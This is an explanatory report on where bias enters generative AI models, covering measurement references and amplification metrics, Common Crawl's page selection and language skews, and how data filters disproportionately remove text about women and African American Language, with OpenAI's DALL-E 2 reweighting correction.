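# Sources of bias in generative AI and the case for transparency

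## What bias means in a generative model and the four places it can enter

A generative model is a program that learns the patterns in a large body of text, pictures or other material and then produces new material of the same kind. ChatGPT writes text this way, and Stable Diffusion makes pictures from a written description. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (Klenk, 2025) contrasts such models with older predictive ones, which classify inputs or estimate probabilities. Complaints of bias in generative models range from pictures in which nearly every doctor is a man to chatbots that lean toward one political side.

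Measurable bias is a systematic difference, across groups or viewpoints, between what a system produces and a stated reference. What counts as bias depends largely on that reference, yet writers on the subject often leave it out. *Should ChatGPT be Biased?* (Ferrara, 2023) defines bias as systematic misrepresentations, attribution errors or factual distortions that favour certain groups or ideas. Identifying a distortion requires an undistorted original to compare it with, and the definition does not name one.

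### From collected data to the answer shown

When someone asks a chat assistant for a picture of a doctor, the result depends on work that began long before the request. A developer gathered material, usually by copying large parts of the public web, and created a dataset by removing what it considered spam or unfit for use.

Next, in pretraining, the model makes predictions about the dataset, such as the next word of a sentence or the picture underneath a layer of random noise, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to shrink the errors. A large model has billions of weights. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. It adjusts the same weights to suit a purpose, for instance by rewarding the kind of answer that human raters preferred. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues,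 2023) describes this two-step routine as what lets one model serve many applications.

When a user types a request, the model receives more than the user's words. The company that runs the assistant puts a system prompt before the request, a set of standing instructions that users normally never see. In many image products, a language model also rewrites the request, so "a doctor" may reach the image model as several sentences about a face, a coat and a clinic. The image model assigns some probability to an enormous number of possible pictures, and sampling draws just one of them, so the same request made a minute later would produce a different picture. Finally, an output filter (a separate program that checks finished outputs against a list of rules) passes, alters or blocks the picture before it reaches the user.

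### One output and three verdicts

In an invented example, women make up 15% of the doctors a model draws, 30% of the doctors in its training images, and 45% of working doctors. A fourth figure is a norm, held by some of the people judging the model, that half of the doctors in such pictures should be women.

| Reference | Women in the reference | Output minus reference | What the difference means |
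|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 30% | −15 points | The model shows fewer women than it learned from |
| Workforce | 45% | −30 points | The pictures misdescribe the profession |
| Norm of equal shares | 50% | −35 points | The pictures fall short of an ideal |

*Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines the bias of an attribute as its observed share minus its expected share in an ideal reference distribution. The third column uses the same subtraction. No adjustment to the model can bring all three rows to zero, because their reference values differ. If the output rose to 45%, the pictures would match the workforce but would be 15 points above the training images and 5 below the norm.

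*Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) cites a Bloomberg experiment in which women made up 7% of the doctors Stable Diffusion generated, compared with 39% of actual doctors.

Researchers have used both the workforce and the equal split as targets. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) calls the first proportional representation and the second demographic parity. It cites an early study by Naik and Nushi, which used the workforce and found that only 8 of 43 occupations came within five points of United States statistics. *FairT2I* (2025) proposes labour statistics as one way to steer an image model, but concedes that limited access to education and discrimination at work helped to produce them, so matching them does not by itself make a model fair. The objection to the equal split is that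 it misrepresents any profession that is not evenly split. Which objection matters more depends on whether the picture is meant to show the world as it is or as it should be, and a request for "a doctor" doesn't specify which.

Tests of bias often don't specify the standard they compare a model against. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) sorted 37 existing fairness tests for AI models by whether their aim is descriptive (what is the case) or normative (what ought to be) and found that more than half specify neither. A low score on such a test shows that a model departs from some standard, but the reader can't tell whether that standard is the world as it is or as it ought to be. A newer test, in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), poses the same scenario in a descriptive and a normative framing and measures how much a model's treatment of matched candidates changes between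 the two.

Even researchers who name their reference may not specify how large a difference from it is too large. Smith and colleagues found this to be common in work on image models, where papers declare an ideal and report a model's distance from it but set no pass-or-fail threshold.

### Amplification

The first row of the table is called amplification, in which outputs are more skewed than the data behind them. Its simplest measure is the output share minus the data share, here 15 − 30 = −15 points for women. Zhang and colleagues explain that this measure doesn't depend on the ideal share. The bias of the output is output minus ideal, and the bias of the data is data minus ideal, so subtracting the second from the first cancels the ideal and leaves output minus data. People who disagree about what share of doctors should be women can therefore still agree that the share in the model's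 outputs is 15 points lower than in its data.

The sign needs care, though. Suppose women make up 80% of nurses in the training images and 65% in the output. The difference is again −15 points, but the output has become more balanced. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, avoid the ambiguity by comparing distances from an even split. With G as the percentage of women in generated images and T as the percentage in training images, they compute

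|G − 50| − |T − 50|

which gives 35 − 20 = +15 for the doctors (amplification) and 15 − 30 = −15 for the nurses (the reverse). The price is that 50% has come back in as a reference. The formula also fails for an occupation that crosses the middle: a move from 60% women to 40% scores zero. Seshadri and colleagues leave such occupations out.

The amplification that Seshadri and colleagues measured depended heavily on which training images they used as the reference. They generated pictures of 62 occupations with Stable Diffusion and compared them with training images whose captions named the same occupation. Amplification averaged 12.57 points. For engineers, the share of women fell from 25% in the training images to 10% in the output. But people who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Among pictures of mechanics, 68% of those showing women had a caption that stated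 the gender, compared with 30% of those showing men. A prompt such as "a photo of the face of an engineer" resembles the captions that leave gender out. Only 10% of the engineers in pictures with those captions were women, the same share as in the output. When Seshadri and colleagues kept only captions without gender words and chose the ones closest in wording to their prompts, average amplification fell to 4.35 points.

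So about two thirds of the apparent amplification came from comparing unlike things. That matters a good deal to a developer looking for the cause, but less to a user who asks the model for an engineer and gets a man nine times in ten.

Measurement adds its own uncertainty, because researchers usually label thousands of generated pictures with a classifier rather than by hand. Zhang and colleagues trained image models that take no text prompt, which removes the caption problem, and used a classifier to label both photographs and outputs. On a collection of celebrity portraits, the average shift was 0.71 points for clear-cut attributes but never fell below 3.25 for attributes that come in degrees. They attribute the gap to the classifier. Many faces are close to its cutoff for attributes that come in degrees, so a small shift in the pictures changes the labels of many of them.

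### Harm by depiction and harm by allocation

If a model generates too few women doctors, any harm comes from how it depicts women. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) adopts an existing distinction between representational harm, in which a system stigmatises or stereotypes a group, and allocative harm, in which it withholds opportunities or resources, such as jobs or loans. The paper adds that people usually discuss allocative harm, because it is easier to measure and more widely recognised as harm.

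With generative models, the emphasis has shifted towards how groups are depicted. Gallegos and colleagues list seven representational harms, including stereotyping, erasure and derogatory language, and two allocational harms, direct and indirect discrimination. The same language model that writes stereotyped stories about a group can also help an employer sort job applications, and Gallegos and colleagues note that representational harms can contribute to allocational ones.

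When a system ranks job applications, the natural reference for judging bias is how it treats an otherwise identical applicant from another group. A tester can change the name on a CV and check whether its ranking changes. A generated picture of a doctor has no such natural reference.

### Why a generator is harder to judge than a classifier

Suresh and Guttag describe a researcher who builds a model to detect heart attacks from medical records. The records show whether each patient had a heart attack, so the researcher can count the cases the model missed and see that it missed more of them among women.

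Bias is hard to define in a generative model because there is often no single correct output, according to *Generative AI and Bias*, a Digital Tattoo tutorial from the University of British Columbia. A model asked for a picture of a doctor can correctly show a man or a woman. Gallegos and colleagues give the example of translating "I am happy" into French, which is *je suis heureux* if the speaker is a man and *je suis heureuse* if the speaker is a woman. A system that always picks the masculine form treats men as the norm, but always picking the feminine would be just as much a guess about the speaker.

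Any bias therefore lies in the distribution of outputs, and one output reveals almost nothing about a distribution. A balanced model will produce seven or more men in ten pictures about 17% of the time. The invented model above, which produces women 15% of the time, will produce ten men in a row about 20% of the time and occasionally four women in ten. A few pictures are therefore weak evidence for or against bias. With 400 pictures, the margin of error around that 15% is about 3.5 percentage points either way, which is small enough to distinguish the model's outputs from its training data.

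In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 400 images for each of four prompts ("a person", "someone" and two similar ones) with each of two commercial image generators, one from Google and one from OpenAI. In both systems, more than 96% of the people pictured appeared white, but Google's system mostly drew women and OpenAI's mostly drew men. An audit of this kind can establish that a skew exists and how large it is, but because it examines only outputs, it cannot establish why the two systems skew in opposite directions on gender.

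### Four places where bias can enter

Bias can enter an image model through the dataset, the training process, the model's design, or the controls that a company places around the model when people use it. For each of these, the last column below gives an invented cause for the shortage of women doctors.

| Place | What belongs to it | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The material collected, and the filters that removed some of it before training | Few pictures of women on the web carried the caption "doctor" |
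| Training process | Human ratings, written principles, synthetic examples (ones a model wrote), and the optimisation that turns a pretrained model into a product | Raters scored pictures of male doctors higher |
| Model design | The architecture, the encoding of the input, the training objective, the sampling settings | Settings favoured the likeliest picture, and the likeliest doctor was a man |
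| Post-generation control | Filters and rewrites of finished outputs, together with hidden instructions and prompt rewriting | A hidden rewrite turned "a doctor" into "a man in a white coat" |

Two of these boundaries are debatable. Sampling belongs with model design because a model's probabilities produce no output until some rule draws from them. Gallegos and colleagues likewise count the ranking of outputs during generation as part of the model when they list where bias arises. Sampling might seem to be a control because it happens while people are using the system, and a company can change its settings without retraining the model.

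Hidden instructions and prompt rewriting also fit awkwardly under the label "post-generation", because they act before generation. Like output filters, though, they lie outside the weights, so an investigator who examined only the model would miss them. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) gave original and rewritten prompts to image models that have no rewriting step. They compared the resulting pictures and identified the rewriting itself as a cause of cultural stereotypes.

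### Other ways to divide the subject

*AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) uses a division close to the fourfold one above. It traces bias to the input data, the model architecture or the training process, but has no separate place for controls at the time of use. Ferrara lists five factors: training data, algorithms, labelling and annotation, product design decisions, and policy decisions, which include guardrails (restrictions that a developer places on a model's behaviour). All but product design fit easily into the four places, because a company's choice to build for one market and neglect another may affect the dataset, the ratings and the hidden instructions at once.

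*Addressing Bias in Generative AI* (Wei, Kumar and Zhang, 2025) traces bias to datasets, algorithms and human subjectivity, and argues that human subjectivity also shapes the other two. This is surely right as an account of causes, because people choose the data, write the rating instructions and set the filters. It is less useful to an investigator, who can't examine human subjectivity directly but can in principle examine a dataset or a list of filter rules.

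Other schemes classify remedies by when an engineer intervenes. *Deconstructing The Ethics of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that traditional machine learning had three categories: pre-processing changes the data, in-processing changes the training, and post-processing changes the outputs. Work on language models added a fourth, intra-processing, which changes how a trained model generates text. The stage at which a remedy is applied isn't necessarily where the bias began, since a filter can hide a skew that came from the data. Researchers also apply the categories differently. Gallegos and colleagues classify prompt changes as pre-processing because the prompt is an input, while Wei and colleagues discuss prompt engineering under post-processing because training is over by then.

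Ferrara lists five ways for people to reduce bias: curating training data, fine-tuning, evaluation and feedback, real-time moderation, and customisation and control. *Generative AI regulation can learn from social media regulation* (2024), citing Ferrara, gives almost the same list as the points at which bias can arise. Both are correct, because wherever people can change a model's outputs, they can either reduce bias or introduce it, by design or by accident. Klenk would not remove every bias, since some serve creativity, style or cultural specificity, and sees the task as distinguishing those from the ones that perpetuate injustice.

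The most complete alternative to these four categories is Suresh and Guttag's life-cycle account, which was written for machine learning in general and lists seven sources of bias. Historical bias exists in the world before anyone collects data. Representation bias comes from samples that miss part of the population, and measurement bias comes from poor proxies, such as using arrests to measure crime. Aggregation bias arises when one model serves groups that need different models, and learning bias arises when the training objective widens gaps between groups. Evaluation bias comes from unrepresentative tests, and deployment bias comes from using a system for a purpose it wasn't designed for.

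This account covers earlier and later stages than the fourfold division, which includes historical bias only once it has reached the dataset and leaves out misuse by customers. Evaluation also fits poorly into the fourfold division, because a benchmark can hide errors without causing them. Suresh and Guttag point to two common face benchmarks in which dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images. Developers who relied on these benchmarks failed to notice how badly their products performed on dark-skinned women's faces.

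Suresh and Guttag also use an example to show why bias should be divided by source. The researcher with the heart-attack model suspects that its training data included too few women, adds more of their records, and the model improves. A colleague has a model that rates job applicants and gives women lower ratings. He also collects many more applications from women, but nothing changes. His labels were scores that people had given to earlier applicants, and those scores were prejudiced, so each new record added more of the same prejudice.

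## The dataset: what is collected and what is filtered out

A hospital can look for the patient records that its heart-attack model lacked, but the developer of a generative model usually can't fill gaps in the data so directly. This is because the dataset comes from the open web, where one program selects which pages to download and several others discard many of them.

Most developers rely on someone else to download web pages. Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit, has been archiving them since 2008 and gives the archive away. According to Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, the archive supplied more than 80% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data of GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Common Crawl cites a count in which 64% of 47 language models used some filtered version of the archive. In a submission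 to a British consultation, Common Crawl says its archive supplies 70–90% of the training tokens for nearly all language models. That figure may be too high, since Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also run their own crawlers.

### How a crawler chooses pages

A crawler downloads a page, collects its links and adds them to a queue of pages to fetch. The queue soon grows beyond what any crawler has the resources to fetch. *February 2026 Crawl and Web Graphs* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Common Crawl's crawl that month took 2.1 billion pages from 37.1 million domains (registered site names). The map of links released with it contained 134.2 million domains, so more than seven in ten known domains contributed no pages to that month's crawl. Common Crawl's main engineer described the archive's share of the web as "very, very small" in an interview for *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*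 (Baack, 2024).

To decide what to fetch, Common Crawl ranks sites by harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate a site from the rest of the web. Common Crawl gives the formula as

H(v) = Σ 1/d(v,u), summed over every other site u

where d(v,u) is the number of links on the shortest path between sites v and u. Each site one link away adds 1 to the score, each site two links away adds a half, and a site with no connecting path adds nothing.

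A hypothetical university site is one link from 1,000 other sites and two links from 100,000 more. Dividing each count by its distance in links gives a score of 1,000 + 50,000 = 51,000. A hypothetical village history society's site, opened last year, is one link from 2 sites, two links from 20 and four links from 100,000, so it scores 2 + 10 + 25,000 = 25,012. The university scores only about twice as high, but the crawler uses rank, and millions of sites can score between them. Replying to Allison (2024) in *URL seeds?*, Sebastian Nagel of Common Crawl said that it samples pages from each domain and that the domain's centrality rank determines the sample size.

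Age, language and prestige affect a site's score only through its links, since the formula has no term for them. A university site from the 1990s has had thirty years to collect links, and a page in English can attract them from writers in any country, whereas a page in Welsh attracts them mostly from other Welsh pages. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, describes the result as over-representation of older, well-linked, English-language institutional sources. Common Crawl's crawler has also favoured English more directly by requesting English content, so a site that offers several languages may return the English version.

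The highest-ranked domains don't gain as much as the formula suggests. Common Crawl warns that they tend to be under-represented, because its crawler limits the load it puts on any one server and obeys site owners who opt out.

In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), who work for Common Crawl's foundation, estimated how uneven the sampling is overall by fitting a statistical model to its crawls from 2020 to 2025. The best-fitting model divides the domains within the crawler's reach into a permanent core, about 40% of them, and a shell of domains that come and go. Because each crawl misses part of the shell, the core makes up more than 40% of any single crawl. The model assumes that the crawler captures the whole core every time, so the 40% is an estimate of unevenness and not a count of favoured sites. Paris and colleagues also point out that no later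 filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched.

*Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (Burns, 2026) offers marketers a free guide to getting their sites into Common Crawl, with the slogan "If you are not in the crawl, you are not in the model." Businesses with marketing staff will follow such advice more often than village history societies will. Orr notes that outsiders don't know how Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own crawlers rank pages, and the summaries of training data that California and the European Union now require haven't changed that.

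### What the crawl contains

*The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* compares Common Crawl's language shares for July 2026 with those of W3Techs, a service that surveys websites.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages | Share of websites (W3Techs) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 40.58% | 49.6% |
| Turkish | 1.35% | 1.6% |
| Persian | 0.70% | 0.9% |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 0.6% |

*The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) points out that the comparison is rough, because one column counts pages and the other counts sites. Still, it doesn't suggest that Common Crawl has a higher share of English than the web as a whole. Most of the skew towards English probably comes from the web itself. Fewer than one person in five speaks English, so it is over-represented relative to the world's population by a factor of two or more.

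Further down the list, a language's share of pages has little to do with its number of speakers. *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (Vaughan, 2025) reports that in September 2025 Japanese had 5.20% of pages, Danish 0.44%, Welsh 0.0094% and Punjabi 0.0074%. Welsh has fewer than a million speakers and Punjabi more than a hundred million, although many Punjabi speakers write online in Urdu, Hindi or English. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) reports that most of the world's 7,613 living languages barely appear in training data, and that fewer than 20 supply the majority of it.

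Common Crawl (2024) acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English, and it has asked volunteers for links to pages in other languages. By September 2025, 67 people had helped to add about 4,700 links. The crawler can find more pages from each link, but 4,700 is a tiny number compared with two billion pages.

The best available evidence of a site's region is the ending of its address. Common Crawl groups country endings by continent and publishes each continent's share by year.

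| Address ending | 2015 | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com and .net (no region) | 76.47% | 60.76% | 44.95% |
| Europe | 4.69% | 21.49% | 29.70% |
| Asia | 0.81% | 5.13% | 8.89% |
| South America | 0.51% | 1.38% | 2.97% |
| Africa | 0.17% | 0.30% | 0.61% |

Africa has about twice Europe's population but about a fiftieth as many web pages. Some African sites use .com, so the true gap is probably smaller, but nobody can tell from these figures how much smaller.

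Europe's share of the crawl more than quadrupled between 2015 and 2017, probably because Common Crawl stopped relying on a list of sites donated by a search engine and began to rank sites by harmonic centrality. Developers who trained on either crawl would have said that they used "the web", which would not have revealed this change in how sites were selected.

### Pictures, captions and generated pictures

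Image-text datasets often start with a program that crawls the web and saves each picture with its alt text, the description a site's author writes for people who can't see the picture. *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (Chen, Hirota and colleagues, 2024) explains that skews can come from the pictures people put online, the way they describe them, and the filtering. For example, the makers of CC3M, a set of about three million captioned pictures, dropped anything that their captions mentioned fewer than 100 times, a rule that mainly excludes rare subjects.

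Baack cites an audit that found a significant amount of offensive content had survived the filtering of LAION-400M, a set of 400 million picture-caption pairs drawn from Common Crawl. Counts of people are easier to find for smaller sets. Chen and colleagues report that in CC3M's validation portion, annotators labelled 3,166 images as showing people with lighter skin and 318 as showing people with darker skin, and 2,231 as showing White people and 16 as showing Middle Eastern people. The validation portion of COCO, another widely used set, had 7,466 images of men and 3,314 of women. These labels record how people looked to annotators, who may have been wrong about some of them, but no plausible error rate could explain a gap as large as the one between 2,231 and 16.

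The web now holds many generated pictures, which crawlers collect along with photographs. If an image model under-represents women doctors and the next model trains on its pictures, the skew could grow with each round. Chen and colleagues tested one round by having Stable Diffusion generate a new picture for every usable caption in CC3M and replacing 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the photographs with the generated versions. They trained OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, on each resulting dataset and measured how often it placed the right picture among its first five results for different groups of people.

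As the share of generated pictures rose, the gap between women and men narrowed, the gap between age groups widened, the gap between lighter and darker skin stayed the same, and the results for ethnicity showed no clear trend. Results were also mixed for two captioning models trained on altered versions of COCO. Chen and colleagues masked the words that would reveal a person's skin tone, then measured how much better a classifier could guess it from each model's captions than from human ones. For one model, the difference rose from 1.1 to 3.1 points when generated pictures replaced all the photographs. For the other, it was 2.2 points both before and after the replacement.

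Generated pictures did not consistently amplify bias, and Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The photographs may already have had much the same skews as the pictures that replaced them. Stable Diffusion also often blurred faces in crowds, so the models trained on its output may have learned less about gender from them. Newer generators produce clear faces, which would remove that accidental benefit. The experiment used about 130 times less data than the original CLIP, the model OpenCLIP is based on. It also trained models that match and describe pictures, not ones that generate them.

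It also stopped after a single round. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, followed models through many generations of training on one another's outputs and found that fairness and the representation of minorities could decline even when the original dataset was balanced. The two results are compatible, because replacing photographs with similar pictures once may change little, while small losses add up over many rounds.

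### From raw crawl to dataset

Developers of serious language models run the raw crawl through a series of filters before training, because it is full of menus, error messages, duplicates, pornography and hate speech. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports on English-language models and identifies eight strategies for keeping out harmful text. It also finds that recent reports tend to describe these strategies only in general terms. The order of the steps varies between developers, but a common pipeline runs roughly as follows.

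**Language identification** software estimates which language a page is in, and the developer keeps the pages in the languages wanted. The most popular filtered versions of Common Crawl keep only English, which removes the 59% of the crawl in other languages. Common Crawl's own detector recognises 160 languages. Vaughan names several it can't recognise, including Buginese, Sardinian and Walloon, so a developer who wanted to keep pages in those languages would have no reliable label to select them by.

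The best-known example of filtering by word list is C4, Google's filtered version of Common Crawl. Its developers deleted any page containing a word from a public list of obscene terms. Baack notes that the list, which mainly targets pornography, also removed innocuous pages by and about LGBTQIA+ people. A word list ignores context, so it removes sex-education pages that contain a listed word along with pornographic ones.

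The list removed a larger share of documents classified as African American Language (AAL) than of the dataset as a whole. AAL is a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak, in which "He at home" is grammatical. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) compares C4 with a version made without the list. The list cut the whole dataset by about 8%, from 395 million documents to 365 million. It cut the documents that an automatic classifier labelled as AAL by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604.

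The choice of list matters too. Stranisci and Hardmeier tried C4's list and one derived from Hatebase, a database of hate speech. The most common matches for C4's list were sexual words, while those for the Hatebase list included "slave", "blacks" and "married to". The Hatebase list could therefore flag an ordinary sentence from a biography or history book as hate speech.

**Quality classifiers.** Here the developer trains a program to recognise good writing, without defining it.

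1. Choose a collection of text to stand for "good", such as Wikipedia.
2. Take an equal amount of random text from the crawl to stand for "bad".
3. Train a classifier to distinguish the two, so that it gives any page x a score s(x) between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the page came from the good collection.
4. Pick a threshold and discard the pages that score below it.

If the classifier is accurate, its score follows a simple relation:

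s(x) / (1 − s(x)) ≈ (frequency of text like x in the good collection) / (frequency of text like x in the crawl)

A page with a score of 0.8 resembles text that is four times as common in the good collection as in the crawl. The score doesn't measure whether the page is true, carefully written or useful, so a worthless page in the right style will score higher than a well-made page in a style the good collection lacks.

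Step 1 therefore determines whose style counts. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenWebText, an open imitation of that last collection, includes a page if its link received at least three upvotes on Reddit. Baack objects that Reddit's users are largely homogeneous and include members of toxic communities, whose votes count as much as anyone's. The filtering threshold can be just as arbitrary. Pile-CC, another popular filtered version of Common Crawl, used a threshold chosen to yield the amount of text its developers needed.

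**Toxicity classifiers** are programs trained on comments that people have labelled as abusive or acceptable. The developer discards text that scores above a threshold, for example 0.8. Different classifiers often disagree. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran three of them over the same sentences. Perspective API, a Google service, flagged 459, profanity-check flagged 2,155, and a classifier built with the FastText library flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged.

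### Whose names disappear

To find out whose mentions the filters remove, Stranisci and Hardmeier drew five samples of about 100,000 English documents each from an August 2024 crawl. They searched the documents for the names of people listed in Wikidata, a public database that records each person's gender and origin, and found an average of about 128,000 mentions per sample. They then applied seven filters and counted the mentions each one removed. Their results use "post-colonial" for people with origins in formerly colonised countries and for minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

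| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as "good" | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
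| Quality classifier, OpenWebText as "good" | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

With all five filters aimed at harmful text, the group that lost most was a group of women, as Stranisci and Hardmeier stress, but the effect on women's share of mentions is small. Women account for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering, and the table's rates imply that C4's word list lowers this to 21.2%. The quality classifiers have a much larger effect in the opposite direction. With OpenWebText as the model of good writing, women's share rises to 24.7%.

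Stranisci and Hardmeier set aside the results for the quality classifiers because those classifiers don't detect harm. But for a developer who wants to know who is left in the dataset, the reason for a removal hardly matters, and the step that removes a third to nearly half of all mentions deserves more attention than the steps that remove under 1%.

Some of the drop in mentions of women also comes from the filters working as intended. Among Western women, the occupation the harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor. Among post-colonial women, models were among the most removed, although they weren't among the most mentioned. Whether this is bias depends on what the filtered text is compared with. It under-represents these women relative to the crawl, but it may be about right if the standard is a norm that excludes pornography.

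The method covers only text about people well known enough to have an entry in a public database. It can't show what happens to text about other people, or to text written by anyone, whether or not they are in the database.

The quality classifiers were worse than random deletion at removing sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful. The Wikipedia version removed 15% of all sentences but only about 10% of the flagged ones. The OpenWebText version removed 45% of all sentences but only 30.7% of the flagged ones, which raised the concentration of flagged sentences in the remaining text by about a quarter.

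### Whose English passes

Language, like names, is a measure of who is in a dataset. Deas and colleagues searched 12 openly available training sets for African American Language (AAL). In most of them, AAL made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents, with the highest share in RedPajama-v2, which its makers filtered only lightly. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, the share was 0.0009%.

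They then tested 16 automatic filters, including language, toxicity and quality classifiers. From RedPajama-v2, they took texts that a dialect classifier rated at least 80% likely to be AAL, and an equal number rated at least 80% likely to be White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans and common on Wikipedia. They ran all 16 filters on both groups and put the scores on a common scale by subtracting each filter's average score and dividing by its standard deviation. Thirteen of the 16 filters were more likely to remove the AAL texts.

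The result fits what other researchers have found about language and toxicity filters, but the dialect classifier is a weak point. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers of AAL check some of the texts the classifier had picked out from C4. The speakers found features of the dialect in only 31% of the texts it rated 80–90% likely to be AAL, and in 23% of those it rated above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. If the same is true of RedPajama-v2, the 16 filters were partly scoring junk, which a quality filter is supposed to remove. The AAL texts were also shorter on average, which may have affected some scores.

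Two of the three filters that did not favour White Mainstream English had Wikipedia text among their examples of good writing, which is surprising because Wikipedia rarely uses African American Language (AAL). One explanation may be that lists of musicians' names look more like Wikipedia than like the rest of the crawl, but Deas and colleagues didn't test this.

A second experiment used AAL from known sources: conversation transcripts, song lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the lyrics or tweets, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. Most filters therefore favor everyday speech, but there is very little of it on the web. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter, which seems right because a filter cannot add conversations that the crawl did not collect.

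The quality of the AAL text in C4 is a problem as well as the quantity. Of the texts that the annotators judged to contain AAL features, they thought 51% were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to be written by humans, and others were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. A model trained on such texts may learn a caricature of AAL.

### How a filter removed women from DALL-E 2's data

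*DALL·E 2 Pre-Training Mitigations* (2022) describes how OpenAI found and corrected a side effect of one filter. Before training DALL·E 2, an image generator announced in 2022, the company used image classifiers to remove sexual and violent pictures from a dataset of several hundred million captioned images.

OpenAI compared a model trained on the filtered data with one trained on the unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women. The filtered model produced men almost exclusively, although nobody had intended to filter out women or chief executives.

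The company suggested two causes. The web may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, so even an accurate filter would remove more pictures of women. The classifiers may also have been biased, flagging harmless pictures of women as sexual more often than those of men.

To check this across the whole dataset, OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" had fallen by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common at the start, "woman" would have gone from 50% of their combined uses to about 48%, a much smaller change than in the pictures of chief executives. The filter may have removed pictures of professional women at a higher rate than average, or the model may have amplified a small shift in its data, but the caption counts aren't enough to tell which.

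OpenAI kept the filter and changed how much each remaining picture counted in training. In its example, half the pictures in a dataset show cats and half show dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Dogs then make up a third of the remaining pictures. Counting each of those dog pictures twice trains the model as though the dataset were still evenly split.

Real datasets don't divide into two labelled kinds, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. It then gave each picture in the filtered set the weight

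w = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

A picture with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, because the filter has made pictures like it four times rarer. Quality classifiers estimate the same kind of ratio, but OpenAI used it to restore material instead of discarding it. OpenAI deliberately kept its own classifier simple so that it would pick up broad categories of picture that the filter had thinned out. A more powerful one might have learned to reproduce the filter exactly.

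The weights brought the frequencies of "man" and "woman" to within about 1% of their values in the unfiltered data. A model that OpenAI fine-tuned with the weights also behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the prompts that had revealed the problem.

The correction works by weighting the pictures that remain, so it cannot restore a kind of picture that the filter removed completely. When only a few of a kind remain, the model is trained heavily on those few. The correction also aimed to match the unfiltered dataset, so even a fully successful correction would only return to a model that drew more men than women as chief executives.

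### What an unfiltered dataset would cost

Developers still need to filter Common Crawl's raw archive, which was never meant for training. Baack reports that Common Crawl deliberately leaves hate speech in the archive so that researchers can study it, and that it expects the people who use the data to remove what they don't want.

Weak filtering can let illegal material through. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the larger successor to LAION-400M, linked to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION took the dataset offline. Such material should be removed even if filtering it out makes a dataset less representative.

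Not everyone whose language the filters remove wants it back. Deas and colleagues asked their three annotators whether texts containing AAL were appropriate for a language model to produce and whether they reinforced stereotypes. C4's word list had already removed many of the worst texts, as intended, but the annotators judged 28.9% of the remaining texts inappropriate and 24.5% stereotyping. These texts had often passed the filter because a writer had misspelled a listed word or replaced some of its letters with asterisks. The percentages are rough, since the annotators agreed little on appropriateness and not at all on stereotypes, but they are a reason not to simply delete the list.

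Filtering for harm also has a technical drawback. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite earlier experiments in which removing toxic text from the training data made models worse at recognising it. A company that wants its model to moderate comments may therefore need to keep some toxic text in the data, even though it doesn't want the model to write such text.

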